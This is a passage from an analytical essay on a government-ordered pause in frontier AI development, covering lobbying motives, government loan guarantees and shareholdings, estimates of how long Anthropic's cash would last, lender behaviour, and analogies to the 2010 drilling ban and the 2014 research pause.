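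Critics suspect that the leading developer wants to halt its competitors while it is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning and preparing to sell shares when its Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. David Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driver's licenses. Amodei replied that his proposals would put the leading companies at a disadvantage (Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*).

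Each could be right about a different rule. A limit on every developer's speed would help the leader stay ahead, while a limit on only the most capable models would let others catch up. Either rule would help some companies against their rivals, so the industry might not lobby as one group. But even Anthropic warned its investors about further government action.

### When the government has money at stake

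A government that guaranteed AI loans would have its own reason to avoid a pause. Suppose it guarantees $50 billion of data center debt and loses 60 cents on each dollar of debt that defaults. If a pause raises the chance of default from 5% to 25%, the expected cost to taxpayers rises from $1.5 billion to $7.5 billion, and the officials who ordered the pause would have to explain the increase.

OpenAI has asked for some kinds of public support and denied wanting others. In an October 2025 letter to the White House, it proposed extending a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers. It also suggested grants, loans or loan guarantees for manufacturers that supply the industry. The next month, after OpenAI's finance chief spoke about federal guarantees, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that "we do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters".

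Owning shares would create a similar conflict. If Sanders's plan gave the public half of Anthropic and OpenAI, the stake would be worth about $1.3 trillion at their recent valuations. A fall as large as the one McCluskey expects for developers would erase almost $900 billion of it, and voters might blame the government that ordered the pause.

Shares can also bring control, but only if they carry enough voting power. The US government took a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel in 2025 and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. That gives it an interest in Intel's share price without much say in how the company is run. With half the votes in a developer, though, the government could replace directors who refused to stop training.

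A government and a company it partly owns can influence each other. The German state of Lower Saxony, for example, holds 20% of Volkswagen's votes, enough to block major decisions. But in 2015 the state's premier let Volkswagen check a speech about its emissions scandal before he delivered it to the state parliament. He said he had only wanted to get the legal facts right.

A government can stop a developer without owning shares in it, as the Commerce Department did when it took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market in June. Public money would therefore give a government more reason to avoid a pause but little more power to impose one, unless the terms of the funding gave it new rights. For example, the government could require every company that accepted a guarantee to disclose its main contracts and give up any claim for compensation if a pause followed.

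Congress could also separate the officials who guarantee loans from those who decide on a pause. It did something similar in 1974, when it split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety.

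## How long a pause could last

A government could sustain a pause only as long as companies, lenders and voters tolerated it, and each would reach a limit at a different time. Companies can run out of cash, fail to replace loans that fall due, break loan conditions (covenants) or lose their researchers, all while their chips go out of date. A company can last longer if it can leave its contracts early.

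### Which limit comes first

For a hyperscaler such as Google or Microsoft, chips would become outdated long before money ran short. A new machine can lose about a quarter of its six-year earnings in one idle year. Hyperscalers also rent some computing they can give up quickly. For example, Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month under a contract it can end on 90 days' notice from 2027 (Kowalski 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*).

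A rich developer such as Anthropic would probably lose researchers before it ran out of cash, because researchers can resign within weeks. OpenAI still loses money and depends on investors for funding, so it could run out of cash before its researchers left.

A neocloud would probably break its loan terms first. Lenders often check every quarter that a borrower has enough cash or income. A company whose profit already falls far short of its interest, as CoreWeave's did in 2025, could be in default about three months after a large tenant stopped paying. A neocloud whose main tenant is Microsoft or Meta could last much longer.

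Political support for a pause could end before any company ran out of money. New York limited its halt on data center permits to a year, and a president who ordered a national pause in early 2027 would be defending it in the 2028 election campaign.

### How long Anthropic's money would last

Anthropic has published enough for a rough estimate. It had $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of September, according to Sean. Anthropic then raised, before fees, about $91.6 billion in its November share offering and $26.0 billion in private share sales to seven companies, including its suppliers Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom (Anthropic, 2026).

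The estimate treats the year to September 2027 as the first year of a research pause, as if the share-sale money had already arrived. It rests on these assumptions:

| Item | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Money at the start | $247 billion, after $2.5 billion in fees |
| Payments for computing and leases | $70.7 billion in the first year, rising by $21.6 billion each year |
| Other costs | $18 billion a year |
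| Revenue | $68 billion a year, half of that, or nothing |
| SpaceXAI contracts | Anthropic gives notice as early as it can |
| Left out | Taxes, interest earned on cash, new borrowing, $14.8 billion of undrawn credit, and any legal relief from contracts |

The figure for first-year payments comes from the November 10 filing described by EconoTimes. The filing also includes $451.6 billion of expected payments by the end of 2030. If yearly payments rise by the same amount each year, they must rise by about $21.6 billion a year to reach that total.

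The figure for other costs comes from the third quarter. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion and its adjusted profit margin was 15%, so its adjusted costs were about $14.4 billion. Computing and infrastructure made up $9.9 billion of that, which leaves about $4.5 billion a quarter for everything else. The adjusted figures exclude a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations, which Rijo reports used no cash. The estimate assumes that Anthropic keeps its staff and doesn't have to pay them cash in place of shares.

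| Revenue during the pause | Shortfall in the first year ($ billion) | How long the money lasts | Without the November share sales | If Anthropic keeps SpaceXAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $68 billion a year | 21 | Just over 4 years | 3 years 1 month | 3 years 3 months |
| $34 billion a year | 55 | 3 years 2 months | 2 years | 2 years 6 months |
| None | 89 | 2 years 4 months | 1 year 5 months | 2 years |

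Anthropic could therefore pay its bills through a one-year pause even if the government also stopped all of the company's sales. Before the share sales, it could have done so with only about five months to spare.

The $21 billion shortfall at present revenue comes from a jump in Anthropic's computing bill, which was running at about $39 billion a year in the third quarter. Over the next 12 months, $70.7 billion falls due. Before the jump, Anthropic was taking in more cash than it spent, and Mowshowitz puts its cash flow in the first half of 2026 at $3.9 billion.

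Revenue might also keep growing for a while, since a research pause would not stop new customers from signing up. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that Anthropic would take in $81.7 billion over the next four quarters if its growth slowed sharply. That much revenue would cut the first-year shortfall to about $7 billion.

In the first row, the money lasts until about the end of 2030. Anthropic's existing commitments then shrink to an average of $30 billion a year, so it could survive a much longer pause if customers kept paying $68 billion a year for models made in 2026. That is very unlikely if idle machines push prices down or developers outside the pause offer something better, so the middle row is a better guide to a long pause.

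The last row probably overstates the bills, because an order that stopped all sales could release Anthropic from some of its contracts.

### What canceling SpaceXAI would change

Anthropic's first-year bill of $70.7 billion seems to include payments to SpaceXAI only until April and May 2027, the earliest dates on which Anthropic could leave. Cape Fear Advisors attribute about $45.8 billion of the payments due by September 2027 to longer-term contracts. That left at most $24 billion for SpaceXAI in the filing they used, less than the roughly $37 billion that a full year at $3.1 billion a month would cost. Subtracting a full year of SpaceXAI payments from the bill would therefore remove more than the bill includes for SpaceXAI.

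Keeping the contracts would add at least $12 billion to the first year's bill and about $37 billion a year after that until the end of 2029. The last column of the table assumes that Anthropic pays the full monthly price through 2029, which would bring total payments close to the $120.5 billion that IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) describes as a ceiling.

PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move off SpaceX's machines would also cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. The contracts have since more than doubled in size, so the move could now cost more, although a research pause would free other machines for the work. If the move cost $5 billion, less than two months of saved fees would cover it. Canceling would make little sense in a one-month pause, however, because Anthropic would still owe three months of fees and could lose the machines just as it wanted to resume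 training.

SpaceX would lose most of the money Anthropic saved. Anthropic brought in 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, according to the Bloomberg report cited by Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*. If Google left as well, SpaceX would lose about $4 billion a month.

### A pause that starts in 2028

On the same assumptions, a pause that began in October 2028 would cost Anthropic about $132 billion in its first year, compared with $89 billion for one that began now. Some of the increase is already fixed by long-term contracts. Cape Fear Advisors found that one group of these contracts costs Anthropic $29.2 billion in 2027 and $44.4 billion in 2028.

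If revenue were still $68 billion, the first-year shortfall would triple to $64 billion. Revenue will probably have grown by then, but it would have to nearly double to cover that year's bills. Growth would also help little if the government stopped sales. With the same $247 billion in the bank, Anthropic would last 1 year and 9 months without revenue, seven months less than it would now.

The real gap could be wider, because Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need even more computing than it has ordered. It could also be narrower, because Anthropic might have more cash by 2028. Amodei said in 2025 that the company plans its purchases around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so that it can still pay if demand is lower than expected. A pause could hold revenue below even that scenario.

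### From one month to three years

The first three rows of this table use the same estimate for Anthropic. The fourth shows how much of a company's debt would fall due if it had taken out five-year loans with evenly spread repayment dates. The last assumes a new machine stands idle for the whole pause while rents fall 18% a year.

| | One month | Six months | One year | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
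| Anthropic's shortfall at present revenue ($ billion) | 2 | 10 | 21 | 127 |
| Shortfall if revenue halves ($ billion) | 5 | 27 | 55 | 229 |
| Shortfall if all sales stop ($ billion) | 7 | 44 | 89 | 331 |
| Share of five-year debt that falls due | 2% | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Share of a machine's six-year rent lost | 2% | 13% | 26% | 64% |

A one-month pause would be only about twice as long as the longer of OpenAI's two pauses in 2026. Developers would lose time, but few loans would fall due and most researchers would wait. During a six-month pause, lenders would check a neocloud's finances in at least one quarterly review, and a developer could use a 90-day exit. Some neoclouds and landlords might fail, but Anthropic would still have more than $200 billion even if its sales had stopped.

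Companies that have to refinance soon probably couldn't withstand a pause much longer than a year, but the strongest developers and the hyperscalers probably could. After three years, Anthropic would have run out of money if its sales had stopped, and would have only $18 billion left if they had halved. Most five-year loans made before the pause would have come due by then, so lenders would have had to decide during the pause whether to lend again. McCluskey found that the length of a pause hardly affects share prices, but his model leaves out bills like these.

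### Why lenders want an end date

Lenders can often wait for their money if they know when the borrower will be able to pay. Suppose a neocloud owes $1 billion and cannot pay during a pause. Its lender could seize the chips and sell them today for $700 million. If the pause lasts two years or less, the neocloud will recover and repay everything with 7% interest for the delay. If it lasts three years, the neocloud will fail, and the chips will sell for $386 million by then, worth about $315 million today.

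If the government announces a two-year pause and the lender believes it, the lender should wait, because full repayment with interest is worth $1 billion today. If the government instead announces no end date, the lender might think the pause is equally likely to last one year or three. The average is still two years, but waiting is then worth only about $658 million, so the lender should seize the chips at once.

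Other lenders would make the same calculation, and if they all sold their chips together, the price would fall below $700 million. An open-ended pause could therefore bankrupt companies that would have survived a fixed one of the same average length. But a fixed end date doesn't help if it is too far off. This lender would also seize the chips immediately if the government announced a three-year pause.

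Lenders would find some conditions for ending a pause easier to judge than others. If a pause lasted until inspectors had checked every large data center, lenders could track the inspectors' progress. But they would have almost no way to estimate when scientists would agree that more capable AI is safe, so they might treat a pause with that condition as permanent. The end of Sanders's data center moratorium would also be hard to predict, since it would come only when Congress passed several new laws.

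However, the purpose of a pause is often to meet a condition, such as developing better safety methods. Lawmakers could compromise with a one-year pause that lapses unless they vote to renew it. Lenders would still have to guess the outcome, but they would know the date of the vote and could extend loans until just after it.

Lenders also have to believe that a pause will end on the announced date. In January 2012, flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on experiments that could make the H5N1 bird flu virus spread more easily, but they didn't end it until a year later.

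### The 2010 ban on deepwater drilling

The US government's ban on deepwater oil drilling shows how an industry with expensive equipment behaved during a pause with a set end date. On April 20, 2010, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and starting a huge oil spill. In late May, the Interior Department ordered a six-month halt to new deepwater drilling, which stopped work on 33 rigs. Wells already producing oil could continue, much as existing models could stay on sale during a research pause.

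Companies that supplied the rigs sued, and on June 22 a federal judge in New Orleans blocked the order. In *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar*, he found that the department had not explained why one accident justified stopping every rig. Most rigs stayed idle anyway, because their operators expected a new order, and the department issued one on July 12. It was due to run until November 30, but the government lifted it on October 12, about four and a half months after the first order.

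After the ban ended, companies still had to meet new safety rules and show that they could contain a blowout, and the department did not approve the first comparable well until February 28, 2011. The halt therefore lasted about nine months in practice, twice as long as the official ban. Seahawk Drilling, which worked in shallow water, filed for bankruptcy that February and blamed slow permits. The effects of a research pause could similarly outlast its official end if the government then required approval for every large training run.

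An internal government estimate predicted that the drilling ban would cause about 23,000 job losses, and a later federal review expected a temporary loss of 8,000 to 12,000 jobs on the Gulf Coast. But the *New York Times* reported in *Job Losses Over Drilling Ban Fail to Materialize* (2010) that by late August, unemployment claims linked to the oil industry were in the hundreds and only two of the 33 rigs had left. Companies were waiting to see how long the ban would last before making large cuts. By the time the ban ended, about five rigs had left, some of them for Africa.

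In *The Labor Market Effects of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Oil Drilling Moratorium* (2014), the economist Joseph Aldy found that employment and wages in Louisiana's coastal parishes, including those that depended most on oil, were higher than he would otherwise have expected. But BP was spending billions of dollars on the cleanup in the same places at the same time. The region as a whole avoided the predicted losses, but the ban by itself may still have eliminated jobs.

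The comparison between the drilling ban and an AI pause is weakest on equipment. Oil under the sea keeps its value while nobody drills, and owners can move a rig that is losing money to another country. Chips lose value quickly, and export controls might prevent their owners from moving them abroad. The ban also affected only one region and was too short to show what lenders would do in a second or third year. It gives stronger evidence that employers keep skilled staff through a short halt, and that a halt can continue after the order that caused it has ended.

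### A research pause that lasted three years

In October 2014, the US government stopped funding certain experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread. It set no end date, saying the pause would last until it adopted a policy for reviewing such work. It did so in December 2017, more than three years later. The pause initially covered about 20 projects, and the National Institutes of Health let roughly half of them resume after reviewing them individually.

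Governments can therefore sustain an open-ended research pause for years, at least when it costs little. The pause affected few scientists, they could do other research, and nobody had lent billions of dollars against their laboratories. It also covered only federal funding, so it did not forbid privately funded experiments. An AI pause would have to bind private companies, whose lenders could not wait three years for a policy to learn whether they would be repaid.
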